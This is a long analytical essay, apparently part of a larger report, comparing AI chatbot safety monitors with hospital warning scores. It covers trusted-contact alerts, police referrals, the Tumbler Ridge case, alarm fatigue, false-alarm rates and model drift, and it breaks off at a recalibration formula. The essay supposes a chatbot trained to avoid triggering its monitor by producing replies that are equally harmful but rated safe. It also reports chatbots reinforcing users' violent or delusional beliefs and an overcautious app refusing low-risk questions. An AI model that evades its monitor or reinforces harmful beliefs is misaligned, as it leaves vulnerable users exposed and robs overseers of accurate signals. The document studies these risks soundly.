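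A contact such as a friend or sister usually has less training than the reviewer who sent the message, whereas escalation on a ward brings in someone with more clinical skill. But the contact can telephone the user or knock on the door, and may know that the user has just lost a job. Although the message gives them very little information, they are in a good position to ask what is wrong.

Telling the user first respects their choice and may prompt them to call the contact themselves, which is the best outcome. But users can remove their contact at any time, presumably even while the reviewers are still reading. People who expect a warning may also stop telling ChatGPT how they feel, and the monitor would then lose its only source of readings.

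It is unclear exactly what triggers an alert to a user's trusted contact. The May announcement refers to self-harm, but OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, a help page for users, refers only to suicide. Many people who injure themselves don't intend to die, and they can't tell from these two descriptions whether OpenAI might alert their contact. A ward with two versions of the NEWS2 chart would have the same problem. The feature also doesn't help users who never name a contact.

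### More than 200 police referrals

OpenAI disclosed in its October post that it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, or a little over two a day. Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the post gave no breakdown by country or type of threat, no figure for an earlier quarter, and no count of flagged conversations or of referrals that led to an arrest. Without these numbers, readers can't tell whether the threshold for referral is too high, too low or about right.

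OpenAI says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, and it cited two news reports as support. One is about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil, whom the authorities accuse of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to the Brazilian government. The police held the man for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son.

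The referral may have saved a child's life if the accusation is true, but if it is false, an innocent man spent almost two months in custody, which is far worse than an unnecessary visit from a ward doctor. His lawyer denies his guilt and complains that OpenAI handed over only what the man typed, without ChatGPT's replies. That complaint has some merit whether or not he is guilty. In the logs of harmed users, chatbots often encouraged the beliefs they were responding to, so an investigator who reads only one side of such an exchange could easily misjudge the other.

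OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but has not committed to publishing error rates or referral counts by country. The most useful additions would be the number of cases its reviewers considered for referral and rejected, and any known outcomes of those cases.

### The dispute over Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI banned a ChatGPT account after detecting activity related to gun violence, but did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026, the account's user killed two family members at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then five students and a staff member at the local secondary school, before dying by suicide. Another 27 people were injured.

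Neither side disputes that the monitor flagged the account eight months before the attack, but they disagree about which threshold the conversations had reached. The Korean lawyer 정 (2026) sets out both positions in the column *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯*. OpenAI says the conversations justified a ban but did not meet its higher internal standard for going to the police. The victims and their families allege that OpenAI's safety team recommended a police report and that management decided on a ban alone. OpenAI denies that a particular executive took part in the decision.

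The Wall Street Journal has also reported that some of OpenAI's safety staff wanted to alert the police (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the Tumbler Ridge community in April 2026 for not alerting them. OpenAI says it would refer the same account to the police under its present rules.

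OpenAI has in effect lowered its threshold for reporting users. In an earlier description of its policy, covered by Gizmodo, reviewers could report a user who posed an imminent threat to others. The April 2026 policy still requires an imminent and credible risk, but OpenAI now says its criteria are flexible, because a user planning an attack may never mention the target, the means or the time.

The old threshold may still have been reasonable when OpenAI set it. Judging that would require knowing how many other accounts OpenAI had banned for violent content without telling the police, and how many of those users went on to hurt someone. Those users are comparable to the Thai patients who scored exactly 5, of whom 13 in 435 deteriorated. If one in 50 of them hurt someone, the case for referring them all is strong, but if one in 50,000 did, the police would be investigating many novelists,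 angry teenagers and people with a morbid interest in crime for each attack they might prevent. OpenAI could count the accounts, but finding out what their users did later would be much harder.

The ban was also an odd response to a sign of danger, since a hospital would not send a patient home for scoring 9 on NEWS2. A ban takes away a tool the user might misuse, but it also ends monitoring of that account and does not change the user's intentions. This user went on to use a second account. Mark Follman, a Mother Jones journalist who has read much of that account's contents, asked OpenAI whether its systems ever flagged it, and the company declined to answer. OpenAI has said that it now detects repeat offenders better. It seems to have had no step between closing the first account and calling the police, such as asking a threat-assessment specialist to contact the family.

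The courts now have to decide whether OpenAI was at fault. Victims and families filed seven lawsuits in San Francisco in April 2026. Another 30 followed in September, including claims from students and staff for the psychological harm of living through the attack. The government of British Columbia sued on 21 September. It wants OpenAI to repay the public money spent after the attack and a court order changing how the company handles conversations that suggest violence. The plaintiffs also argue that GPT-4o was a defective product because it accepted and reinforced the user's violent thinking. On that view, the failure began with the chatbot's replies, long before anyone had to decide whether to contact the police.

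정 points out that several central facts remain unproven, including how specific the conversations were, who made the decision, and whether a police report would have stopped the attack. A company's internal threshold also doesn't settle its legal duty, since the law could have required OpenAI to act on conversations that were serious but fell below its own threshold.

A company that screens conversations and employs people to review them may carry more legal responsibility than one that never looks, because it can no longer claim ignorance. This gives companies an incentive not to monitor. Reporting users too readily also has legal risks. In South Korea, for example, a company that hands conversations to investigators may have to show that someone's life or safety was in urgent danger.

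정 recommends that companies decide in advance how specific and how imminent a threat must be and who makes the decision, and that they record the reasons in a form nobody can alter later. OpenAI's flexible criteria are hard to reconcile with this recommendation. They let reviewers act on a conversation that is vague but frightening, but they make it harder to check afterwards whether reviewers followed the rule. NEWS2 combines fixed, public thresholds with some flexibility. The chart shows what the score was at the time, and any nurse who is worried can call for help even when the score is below the threshold.

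## False alarms and alarm fatigue

A threshold is only useful while the people who receive the alerts take them seriously. Alarm fatigue means that people respond more slowly or weakly to alarms after many that needed no action. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) describes a death that the American press reported in 2010. The patient's monitor had given several low-heart-rate alarms before the cardiac arrest, but nobody working on the unit that day remembered hearing them.

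Alarm fatigue is partly learned, because people tend to respond to an alarm about as often as it has been right. If nine in ten alarms have been false, the next one probably is too, so ignoring it is a reasonable bet. But true alarms sound the same as false ones, so staff who ignore most alarms will also ignore most of the true ones. If a monitor detects 90% of dangerous events and staff answer one alarm in ten at random, they will respond to only 9% of those events.

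Workload also contributes to alarm fatigue. *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses*, a review, reports that intensive care nurses spend 35% of their working hours reacting to alarms. Answering another alarm means leaving other work undone, so a busy nurse has to be surer that an alarm matters before going to look. In interviews for *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue*, one nurse said that "your threshold for alarms increases", as it does with a drug. Another described silencing an alarm without checking it if the same one had been sounding for days.

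Extra staff would reduce the workload, but they wouldn't restore trust in an alarm that is nearly always wrong. Researchers don't always separate workload from loss of trust. Michels, Gilbert and colleagues (2025) note in *Alarm fatigue in healthcare* that "alarm fatigue" has no agreed definition.

### How many hospital alarms are false

Drew and colleagues recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors in five intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco, for 31 days. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. About 85% appeared only as text on a screen. The other 381,560 made a sound, an average of 187 per occupied bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

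Four nurse scientists then checked 12,671 audible alarms of six types that warn of abnormal heart rhythms and judged 88.8% of them false. One patient, whose weak electrical signal the software often failed to pick up, produced 5,725 of these alarms. Even if all of that patient's alarms were false, the rate among the other patients would still be about 80%.

Some correct alarms also needed no action. The nurses confirmed 168 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm, excluding those from one patient whose implanted device stopped each episode. Only 12 of these episodes reached 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines recommend drug treatment, and all 12 were life-threatening. Only about one in 300 ventricular tachycardia alarms, including the false ones, was for an episode that long. A nurse could learn to ignore this alarm even if the software never made a mistake.

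### Do staff respond more slowly?

*Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) analysed two months of alarms from three Swedish emergency departments. In the two larger ones, an alarm sounded every 30 seconds on average. Staff confirmed the most severe alarms after a median of 11 seconds and less severe ones after 132 seconds.

Both times rose with the number of alarms per hour. An extra 100 alarms an hour went with a delay of less than one second for severe alarms and about 21 seconds for the others. So staff seem to keep responding quickly to the alarms they consider urgent and let the rest wait. One nurse compared the situation to the boy who cried wolf. A doctor described a different problem, which is that everyone on the team may assume an alarm is someone else's job.

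The study can't show how much of the delay came from distrust. Busy hours bring both more alarms and more work, and Johansson and colleagues did not know which alarms were false. The less severe alarms also stop on their own if the patient's readings return to normal, so some of the long delays may have been harmless.

Research by Christopher Bonafide of the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia and colleagues supports the idea that several causes are involved. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports their finding that nurses' response times in children's hospitals depended on how long the nurse had been working, how ill the child was, how many patients the nurse had, and physical and mental fatigue. An experiment that varied the share of false alarms but kept the workload constant would give a clearer answer.

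### Remedies and what they can miss

Raising the threshold is the simplest way to reduce alarms, but it also means missing more true cases, as happened in the Thai hospital. *Predicting Clinical Deterioration in Hospitals* (Jalali, Tang and colleagues, 2021) tested models that predict unplanned transfers to intensive care. A stricter threshold cut the number of alerts by about two-thirds, but the share of transfers caught fell from 80–85% to 56–63%. The other remedies are meant to remove false alarms while keeping the true ones.

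A monitor can wait a short time before it sounds. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* reports that 87% of 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan newborn unit lasted 30 seconds or less, so a 30-second delay would have prevented most of them. In San Francisco, the same delay would have removed 156 of the 168 correct alarms for ventricular tachycardia and kept the 12 dangerous ones. But those 12 would have sounded 30 seconds late, a long time if the heart is barely pumping. These figures come from past recordings and don't show that patients would have been as safe. A conversation monitor could wait for a second worrying message before alerting anyone, but it would miss the users who send only one.

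Staff can also set limits for each patient. One patient in San Francisco had a lasting irregular heart rhythm and a heart rate of 130 to 135, just above the hospital's standard limit of 130. The nurse did not change the settings, and the monitor gave an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days. Drew and colleagues suggest that a limit of 150 would have been reasonable. But with that limit, a real rise to 145 could go unnoticed.

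Adjusting alarm limits has had mixed results. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* (Ferreira, Carrajola and Catalão, 2026) reviewed nine studies. In one, on a children's unit, changing the limits for heart rate and breathing rate by about 15% reduced alarms that needed no action by up to 43%. In another, the total number of alarms rose after staff adjusted the limits. In AI conversations, a personal limit might allow more dark material from a crime novelist before raising an alarm, but it could then miss signs that the novelist had become suicidal.

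Removing duplicates would help most with the few patients who set off a large share of the alarms. The San Francisco patient with the irregular rhythm set off 15,296 alarms for that rhythm alone. Drew and colleagues recommend an alarm only when the rhythm starts or stops, which would have left very few of these alarms. However, a repeated alarm sometimes signals a new event or a worsening problem. In the Raine case, the 377 messages that OpenAI's checks allegedly flagged could have gone to one reviewer as a single case instead of 377 separate alerts. Grouping them would have been an improvement only if the case also showed that the weekly count was rising.

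Tiers of urgency let staff respond quickly to a few alarms and more slowly to the rest. The Swedish response times suggest that this works, but also that alarms in the lower tier can go unanswered. A quarter of the less severe alarms went almost 15 minutes or longer without a response. A patient whose alarm is wrongly placed in the lower tier may therefore be worse off than if there were no tiers. Top-tier alarms also have to be accurate for staff to keep treating them as urgent. In San Francisco, 67% of the alarms for a stopped heart were false.

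Finally, a second check can reject false alarms before they reach a person. It works best if it uses information that the first one lacked. The San Francisco monitors displayed only two of seven available views of the heart's electrical activity. In some false alarms, interference that looked like a deadly rhythm affected every view but one, and that one was often not displayed. Drew and colleagues therefore want the software to use all seven. However, a second check can also reject a true alarm without anyone finding out.

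Training can also help, though the gain in one study was small. After nurses received a manual on alarm management, the share of alarms they handled effectively rose from 38.9% to 46.9%, according to *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*.

Hospitals often combine several of these measures. Ong, Vidanes and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units*, found that the reported benefits varied and that the evidence did not show combinations to be better than single measures. They are also unsure whether the improvements last. Ferreira and colleagues add that most of the studies they reviewed were observational or local improvement projects, which rarely checked what happened to patients. A quieter ward is good for everyone on it, but a ward can also become quieter because someone has switched off a monitor.

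### Alerts per million ChatGPT users

False alarms are a larger problem for conversation monitors because true cases are rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week (1,500 per million) have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent.

Suppose a detector has a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 85%, as Sword Health's system did on simulated conversations. The table shows the expected results for one week with a million users, at that specificity and at 99%.

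| | Specificity 85% | Specificity 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts | 1,380 | 1,380 |
| False alerts | 149,775 | 9,985 |
| All alerts | 151,155 | 11,365 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.9% | 12.1% |
| Users at risk with no alert | 120 | 120 |

About one alert in 110 is correct at the lower specificity, compared with about one in eight at the higher one, and the detector finds the same people in both cases. Raising the sensitivity to 100% instead of raising the specificity would add only 120 correct alerts and leave all 149,775 false ones. For a rare risk, a company that wants to reduce the burden on its staff should therefore improve specificity first.

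This is only an illustration, because a detector's accuracy on a test set won't be the same on real users. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (Nelson, Wong and colleagues, 2025) shows how much accuracy can differ between datasets. The paper's filter, made by the health company Verily, detects mental health crises in single messages. On Verily's own 1,800 simulated messages, it had a sensitivity of 99.0% and a specificity of 99.2%. On 794 messages from another collection, sensitivity was almost the same, but specificity fell to 85.9%. If 0.15% of messages were crises, about 16% of alerts would be correct at the first specificity and about 1% at the second.

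The harmless messages in Verily's own set probably made the task too easy, because they covered topics like appointments, insurance and laboratory results, which hardly resemble a crisis. Real users also write about grief, song lyrics and bad days at work. Eight of the nine authors work for Verily, but they still conclude that even the best detectors will produce many false alarms where crises are rare, and that people need to check the alerts.

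OpenAI's 0.15% is uncertain for the same reason. A classifier that wrongly flagged only one user in a thousand would produce a rate of 0.1% even if nobody was at risk. OpenAI acknowledges that small differences in measurement can change its figures significantly, but doesn't explain in its post how it corrected for false positives. If the true share were 0.05%, the positive predictive value in the right-hand column would fall from 12% to about 4%.

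Sword Health's figures also cover single conversations, while OpenAI's cover users over a week. Each extra conversation a user has that week is another chance of a false alert, so the detector would wrongly flag more users than the table shows.

### What a second check adds

Suppose a second detector checks every alert from the right-hand column of the table, confirming 95% of the correct alerts and rejecting 90% of the false ones. The result depends heavily on whether the two detectors make the same mistakes.

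| | Correct alerts | False alerts | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No second check | 1,380 | 9,985 | 12% |
| Second check with independent errors | 1,311 | 999 | 57% |
| Second check that shares some errors | 1,311 | 4,993 | 21% |

The last row assumes that half of the false alerts come from conversations that are hard for any detector, such as fiction about suicide. It also assumes that the second check rejects only 10% of these alerts but 90% of the others. The company then has five times as many false alerts as it would expect from multiplying the two error rates.

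Even with independent errors, the second check rejects the alerts for 69 people who were at risk, which raises the number of at-risk people without an alert from 120 to 189. Every further check that can only reject alerts will add to that number, so a long chain of checks can end up with few false alarms but poor sensitivity.

Detectors built from language models probably share errors, since they learn from similar text. *aipsy-judge* (2026) compares automated judges of chatbot conversations with a psychologist. The judges differed in how readily they flagged a crisis, but they largely agreed on which turns contained signs of one. Measured against the psychologist's judgment, their errors were more often false alarms than misses. Because the judges largely agreed on the turns, they must have shared many of these false alarms.

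Asking the same model several times removes only its random errors. In the first half of the Ash audit, Stamatis and colleagues sent a missed conversation to clinicians if it was flagged in at least one of four readings. The clinicians confirmed 45 of 276, or 16%. In the second half, a conversation needed at least three flags, and the clinicians confirmed 35 of 68, or 51%. The stricter rule gave them far fewer conversations to read. It may also have excluded some true cases, but the samples came from different months, so the drop from 45 to 35 could be chance.

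In the random sample of 600 Ash conversations, the judge wrongly flagged five even under the stricter rule. A model that makes the same mistake in three of four readings is unlikely to correct it in a fifth. A second check is more likely to catch the mistake if it uses different information, such as the user's earlier conversations.

### Who receives the false alarms

Reviewers get the most alerts. If each alert takes five minutes to read, one person can check 480 in a 40-hour week. A million users would then require 24 reviewers at the higher specificity and 315 at the lower one. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) estimates that more than a million ChatGPT users discuss suicide or self-harm each week. If they are 0.15% of weekly users, ChatGPT has at least 670 million. OpenAI would then need about 16,000 reviewers at the higher specificity and 210,000 at the lower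 one. OpenAI describes the team that reviews Trusted Contact cases as small, so its software must discard nearly all the doubtful cases before a person sees them. This protects reviewers from fatigue but leaves most decisions to the software.

Computer-security analysts have a similar job. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) cites measurements from one large organisation, where about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to real attacks. The survey also defines an uninvestigated rate, the share of alerts on which nobody makes a decision. Companies that monitor conversations could publish this rate for their own alerts. They could also mix old cases with known answers into the review queue to see whether reviewers miss more of them late in a shift.

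Reading about suicide all day may wear reviewers down faster than monitor alarms wear down nurses. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* cites research in which 75% to 79% of intensive care nurses reported stress and sleep disturbance related to alarms.

Unlike a reviewer, a relative or friend may get only one or two messages in their life. They are unlikely to become numb to them, but a single false alarm could make them doubt the next message. A false alarm could also hurt the user. The psychologist Jennifer Lockman told NPR that people who are seriously thinking about suicide believe they are a burden on others. A mistaken message that sends a sister rushing over could reinforce that belief. OpenAI said Trusted Contact had seen "good adoption" but gave no numbers, so outsiders can't estimate how many contacts are getting such messages.

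OpenAI makes a little over two referrals a day to the police, which is too few to cause alarm fatigue, especially if they go to different forces. The risk would grow if every AI company reported users, or if the reports seldom led to anything. An officer who finds that the first three people reported were only writing novels may investigate the fourth less carefully.

When a chatbot responds to a mistaken flag with a message about a crisis line, the user receives a false alarm. At a specificity of 85%, 15% of harmless users would get this message each week, or about eight messages a year for the average user. At 99%, the average user would get one every two years. In practice, most people would never see the message, while a bereaved parent or a nurse who asks about overdoses might see it every week. Those users would probably learn to skip it, as nurses learn to silence alarms, and might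 then skip it in a real crisis.

Staff in the Swedish emergency departments told Johansson and colleagues that patients lay listening to the alarms for hours without knowing why they were sounding or why nobody came. A chatbot could reduce a similar problem for its users by varying its response. After first mentioning the crisis line, it could ask how the person is doing, and repeat the number only if the danger seems to have grown.

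### Automated reviewers

A language model doesn't get tired, so it can check its ten-thousandth alert as carefully as its first. But its mistakes can be systematic. A tired reviewer may miss a case that a colleague would catch an hour later, whereas a model that misreads a kind of message will usually misread it for every user who writes that way.

These errors can go in either direction. The judges in *aipsy-judge* flagged too much. OpenAI reports in *Helping people when they need it most* that when its filters failed to block harmful content, it was usually because the classifier had underestimated how serious the content was. If a company uses the same kind of model to detect risk and to check the alerts, its statistics may not reveal either error. To find them, it would need people to read a random sample of conversations, including unflagged ones.

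*aipsy-judge* defends flagging too much because a false alarm only requires a second look, while a missed crisis may end in a death. This is a good argument about a single alert, but across a million users the second looks add up to thousands of hours, and reviewers who are short of time may miss the crisis anyway.

An automated reviewer's consistency can also hide disagreement among human reviewers. When clinicians judged whether ChatGPT's replies in sensitive conversations were desirable, they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. An automated reviewer trained on one clinician's ratings would apply that clinician's view to everyone, and the results would look more certain than they are.

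A cautious system may also give less useful answers. Stamatis and colleagues put 30 questions about suicide to Ash and several general chatbots, and counted how often each gave a direct answer. Ash never directly answered the questions that clinicians had rated as high risk, while GPT-5.1 did so 79% of the time. But Ash also gave direct answers to very low-risk questions only about 5% of the time, while the three GPT-5 models always did. An app for people in distress may do well to answer indirectly and ask why the person wants to know, but an indirect answer doesn't help a student writing an essay on suicide prevention.

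## How a score loses accuracy once people act on it

Some alerts look false because staff acted on them and prevented the deterioration. Suppose a warning score raises alerts for 100 patients on a ward, 40 of whom would deteriorate without help. Staff respond to every alert and prevent half of these deteriorations. The records then show 20 deteriorations after 100 alerts, a positive predictive value of 20%. If nobody had acted on the alerts, the same score would have had a positive predictive value of 40%.

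Measured sensitivity falls too. If the score also misses 10 patients who deteriorate, it catches 40 of the 50 who would deteriorate without help, or 80%. The records show only 20 out of 30, or 67%, because the 20 prevented cases drop out of the count while the missed ones stay in it. If help had prevented all 40 deteriorations, every alert would look false. This effect is called the treatment paradox. Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019) point out in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success* that the better a model and the response to it work, the faster the model will appear to degrade.

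A hospital could abandon a useful score for this reason, but it could also use the paradox to excuse a bad one. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) raises the possibility that the paradox contributed to the poor results of Epic's first sepsis model in Michigan. The paradox can't explain much of those results. The model missed 1,709 cases of sepsis and correctly flagged 843. For its true sensitivity to have been 80%, about 6,000 of its alerts, nearly all of those that looked false, would have had to prevent a case.

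### Retraining and self-fulfilling predictions

If the hospital retrains the score on the ward's new records, it will predict a 20% risk of deterioration for patients like these, which is accurate only if they get help. With an alert threshold of 30%, they would no longer trigger an alert, staff would stop coming, and their deterioration rate would return to 40%. The next retraining would bring the alerts back.

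*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) recommends models that estimate a patient's risk separately for each treatment option, for example 20% with fluids and 40% without. Ideally, these models use data from randomised trials. Models built from ordinary records depend on the often doubtful assumption that the records include everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome.

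Acting on a prediction can also make it come true. In an example from Balcarcel and colleagues, a hospital offers an artificial lung only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model predicts a 9% chance for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant, so the hospital doesn't offer the artificial lung, and the patient dies. After retraining on such cases, the model predicts 0%, and nobody finds out whether the artificial lung would have helped.

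The usual accuracy measures can't detect this kind of harm. van Amsterdam and colleagues imagine a hospital that gives radiotherapy to everyone with a certain advanced cancer, then restricts it to patients whom a model gives a good chance of surviving six months. Patients with slow-growing tumours live longer, so they keep the treatment. Patients with fast-growing tumours lose it, even though their tumours respond to it better. Suppose there are 100 patients of each kind, and 60 of the slow group and 40 of the fast group survived six months under the old policy. If only 20 of the fast group survive that long without radiotherapy, the new policy results in 20 more deaths within six months. The model's AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.71, because survival now differs more between the two groups.

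When staff start treating high-risk patients who previously got no treatment, a fall in AUROC suggests that the treatment helps, and a rise suggests that it does harm. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove this for a simple case with one yes-or-no feature and an old policy of treating everybody or nobody. They also prove that a model that is well calibrated both before and after it comes into use has not improved anyone's treatment, because either nobody's treatment changed or it changed only for people to whom it made no difference.

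### How staff record the observations

Staff may change the readings they record once they know what a score leads to. In *Manifestations and Potential Consequences of Information Distortion in Electronic Nursing Records*, a nurse explains that doctors order restraints only for patients with a high risk score, so "we might rate them higher than actual". Doctors can also change the threshold. Nurses in *Clinician Perspectives of Barriers to Effective Implementation of a Rapid Response System* described doctors who altered a patient's calling criteria to prevent more emergency calls, sometimes without properly assessing the patient. This evidence comes from interviews, so it shows that both things happen but not how often.

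Readings that cluster just below a trigger may come from how staff measure, even when they look like evidence of manipulation. Fogarty, West and colleagues, in *Error in respiratory rate measurement by direct observation*, examined 843,006 breathing rates from patients in Nottingham with suspected or confirmed Covid-19. NEWS2 adds 2 points when the rate rises from 20 to 21. Staff recorded 20 about 27% more often than a smooth curve would predict, and 21 less than a third as often. But they also recorded 22 more often than 21, and even numbers were more common throughout. Fogarty and colleagues conclude that staff probably counted breaths for 30 seconds and doubled the result, which can never give an odd number such as 21. A patient who really takes 21 breaths a minute may still score 2 points too low.

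*The quality of vital signs measurements and value preferences* (Jackson, Woods and colleagues, 2023) estimates that 11.3% of 4.4 million temperatures in Oxford were wrongly entered as exactly 36.0°C. Habit probably explains this too. The error was more common when the patient's previous readings had been normal, so some staff may have skipped the thermometer for patients who seemed well. A temperature of 36.0°C adds a point to the NEWS2 score and 36.1°C doesn't, so staff were very unlikely to be trying to keep scores down.

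Staff who add up scores by hand also make mistakes. Clifton, Clifton and colleagues (2015), in *‘Errors’ and omissions in paper-based early warning scores*, checked 16,795 sets of observations from 200 surgical patients. Staff failed to record an alerting score for a third of the sets that should have had one. Some of these mistakes may have reflected staff's judgement of the patient. When staff wrongly recorded a score too low for an alert, 73% of the next sets were also below the alert level, compared with 46% after a correct alert. Clifton and colleagues infer that staff knew something the score left out. The difference could also arise because a small mistake changes the alert only if the score is near the threshold, and such patients are more likely to be below it next time anyway. Software would remove the arithmetic errors, but also any judgement they reflected.

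Readings are often missing at night. In one English hospital, 47% of patients who scored 7 or 8 on a similar scale in the late evening had no further vital signs recorded for six hours. *A fundamental conflict of care* found that nurses weighed the need for each reading against the patient's need for sleep. They were less inclined to wake people with long-term conditions or those near the end of life, and patients with dementia or chronic lung disease could get too few checks as a result.

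### What the timing of a reading reveals

A blood test at three in the morning usually means that somebody is worried about the patient. *Biases in electronic health record data* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018) covers 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. Whether a test was ordered was associated with survival for 233 of 272 kinds of laboratory test. For 118 of the 174 tests where the comparison was possible, the timing of the order predicted three-year survival better than the result did.

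A score trained on hospital records partly reflects staff habits, such as when they order tests. It could lose accuracy if the hospital began testing everyone at fixed times, even if the patients and the laboratory stayed the same. Better instruments can also reduce accuracy. On a cancer ward in Chicago, breathing rates recorded by staff predicted transfer to intensive care slightly better than rates from a sensor, perhaps because staff counted more carefully when a patient looked ill. Only five patients were transferred, so this is weak evidence.

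Message times may be informative in the same way, and may become unreliable just as easily. If a monitor has been trained to score long sessions after midnight as higher risk, a new daily evening reminder could change when people write without changing anyone's health. Missing messages are also ambiguous, because a user who stops writing may have recovered, gone to bed, or moved to another chatbot.

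The hospital evidence on thresholds suggests further problems. A language model that rates messages from 0 to 10 might favour certain numbers, as nurses favour even ones, and this would matter most if a favoured number was next to the threshold. Human reviewers who know that the label "imminent" leads to a police referral may hesitate to choose it. The most serious problem would arise if a developer trained the chatbot to avoid triggering the monitor. The chatbot could then learn replies that are just as harmful but that the detector rates as safe, so the monitor would raise fewer alerts and appear to work better than before.

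### When the monitor changes the conversation

On a ward, hours may pass between an alert and the next reading. In a conversation, the monitor can affect its own next input within one turn, because it changes the chatbot's reply, which affects the user's next message, and that message is what the monitor scores next.

Suppose the risk reading rises by 0.1 after each ordinary reply and falls by 0.2 after a careful one, and the monitor asks for a careful reply whenever the reading reaches 0.5. The readings would run 0.4, 0.5, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.3, and keep repeating. An auditor would see an alert every three turns in a conversation that never got worse, and might conclude that the monitor was oversensitive. If they switched it off, the reading would reach 0.8 five turns after the last 0.3. With simulated users, researchers can run the conversation from the same point with and without the monitor,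 as Sword Health did, but they can't rerun a real person's conversation.

Responding to an alert can also do harm. If an alert makes the chatbot refuse to discuss a subject, and the refusal leaves a lonely user more desperate, the alert will look more accurate than it would have otherwise. Van Amsterdam and colleagues warn about this case, where measured accuracy rises because the response did harm. A company that tracks only how often its alerts prove correct could therefore keep a harmful response and drop a helpful one.

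### Users who know someone may be reading

Users can change what they type once they learn about a monitor, whereas a patient who learns about a warning score still has a pulse to measure. Suppose a monitor detects 80% of at-risk users who write openly about how they feel. If 30% of at-risk users stop doing so and the monitor misses all of them, its overall sensitivity falls to 56%. The company would see about 30% fewer correct alerts and could easily mistake the drop for an improvement in its users' health.

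Many people seem to turn to chatbots because no human is involved. In *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), a study of people who had used AI in a mental health crisis, the most common reasons were ease of access, fear of human judgement and fear of burdening another person. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 adults who had recently had mental health problems and had turned to AI for support. Most already had professional care, and their most common reason for using AI was not wanting to burden others. The more severe their problems were, the less they wanted the chatbot to escalate a crisis. The people most in need of monitoring may therefore be the most likely to hide from it, although a preference in a survey doesn't show what someone would do.

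Evidence on actual behaviour partly suggests the opposite. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users. Of these, 82% considered chatbot conversations sensitive and most doubted their own would stay private, yet 47% had discussed their health with ChatGPT. In interviews for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026), almost all participants said they shared more when a chatbot seemed empathetic. Most took no steps to protect their privacy, though a few limited what they used the chatbot for.

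Perhaps many users are open because they don't know who can read their chats. A June 2026 survey by the privacy company DuckDuckGo, *56% of AI enthusiasts (and a third of all users) tell chatbots*, found that only 25% of people knew that the government can subpoena their chats. Al-Sibai's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* reports that many users reacted angrily when OpenAI disclosed that reviewers could pass threatening conversations to the police. In Malwarebytes' *90% of people don’t trust AI with their data*, 43% of respondents said they had stopped using ChatGPT over privacy concerns. However, Malwarebytes sells security software, and a loss on that scale is hard to reconcile with ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of weekly users.

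None of these studies compared what users wrote when they had been told about a safety monitor with what a separate, uninformed group wrote. That experiment would be fairly easy to run with volunteers and more useful than another survey. Until someone runs it, a fall in alerts after a company announces new monitoring could mean either that fewer people are at risk or that fewer are willing to disclose it.

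### A new model every few months

According to *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, every prediction model has an expiry date, usually unstated, because patients, treatments and methods of measurement change. Hospitals have years to notice most of these changes. AI companies replace their chat models every few months, and because the chatbot writes half of the conversation that the monitor reads, a new model can change what is normal in every conversation at once.

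Changing the model can cause the cumulative sum from earlier, with its reference level of 0.25, to raise false alerts or miss a rise in the score. If harmless conversations with the old model averaged 0.2, few of them would trigger an alert. If the next model is chattier and they average 0.3, any that stays at that level for 12 turns will trigger one. If they average 0.1 instead, a conversation's score could double from its normal level and add nothing to the sum.

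These changes can be large. In the *DelusionEval* tests, GPT-4o gave delusional replies about three times as often as GPT-5.4, so a rate typical of GPT-4o would be alarming in GPT-5.4. Users may also write differently to a new model, and the detector will change too if the company builds it on the same technology.

One quick fix is to reset the threshold at each release so that the same share of conversations, say 1%, triggers an alert. This keeps the workload steady, but it would hide a real decline in safety. If the new model is twice as likely to encourage a delusion, the company will still see alerts in 1% of conversations. The company therefore also needs a fixed standard for comparing models, such as human ratings of a random sample of each model's conversations.

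A more careful repair is recalibration, which adjusts the predicted risks to match the observed ones:

log-odds(new risk) = *a* + *b* × log-odds(old risk)

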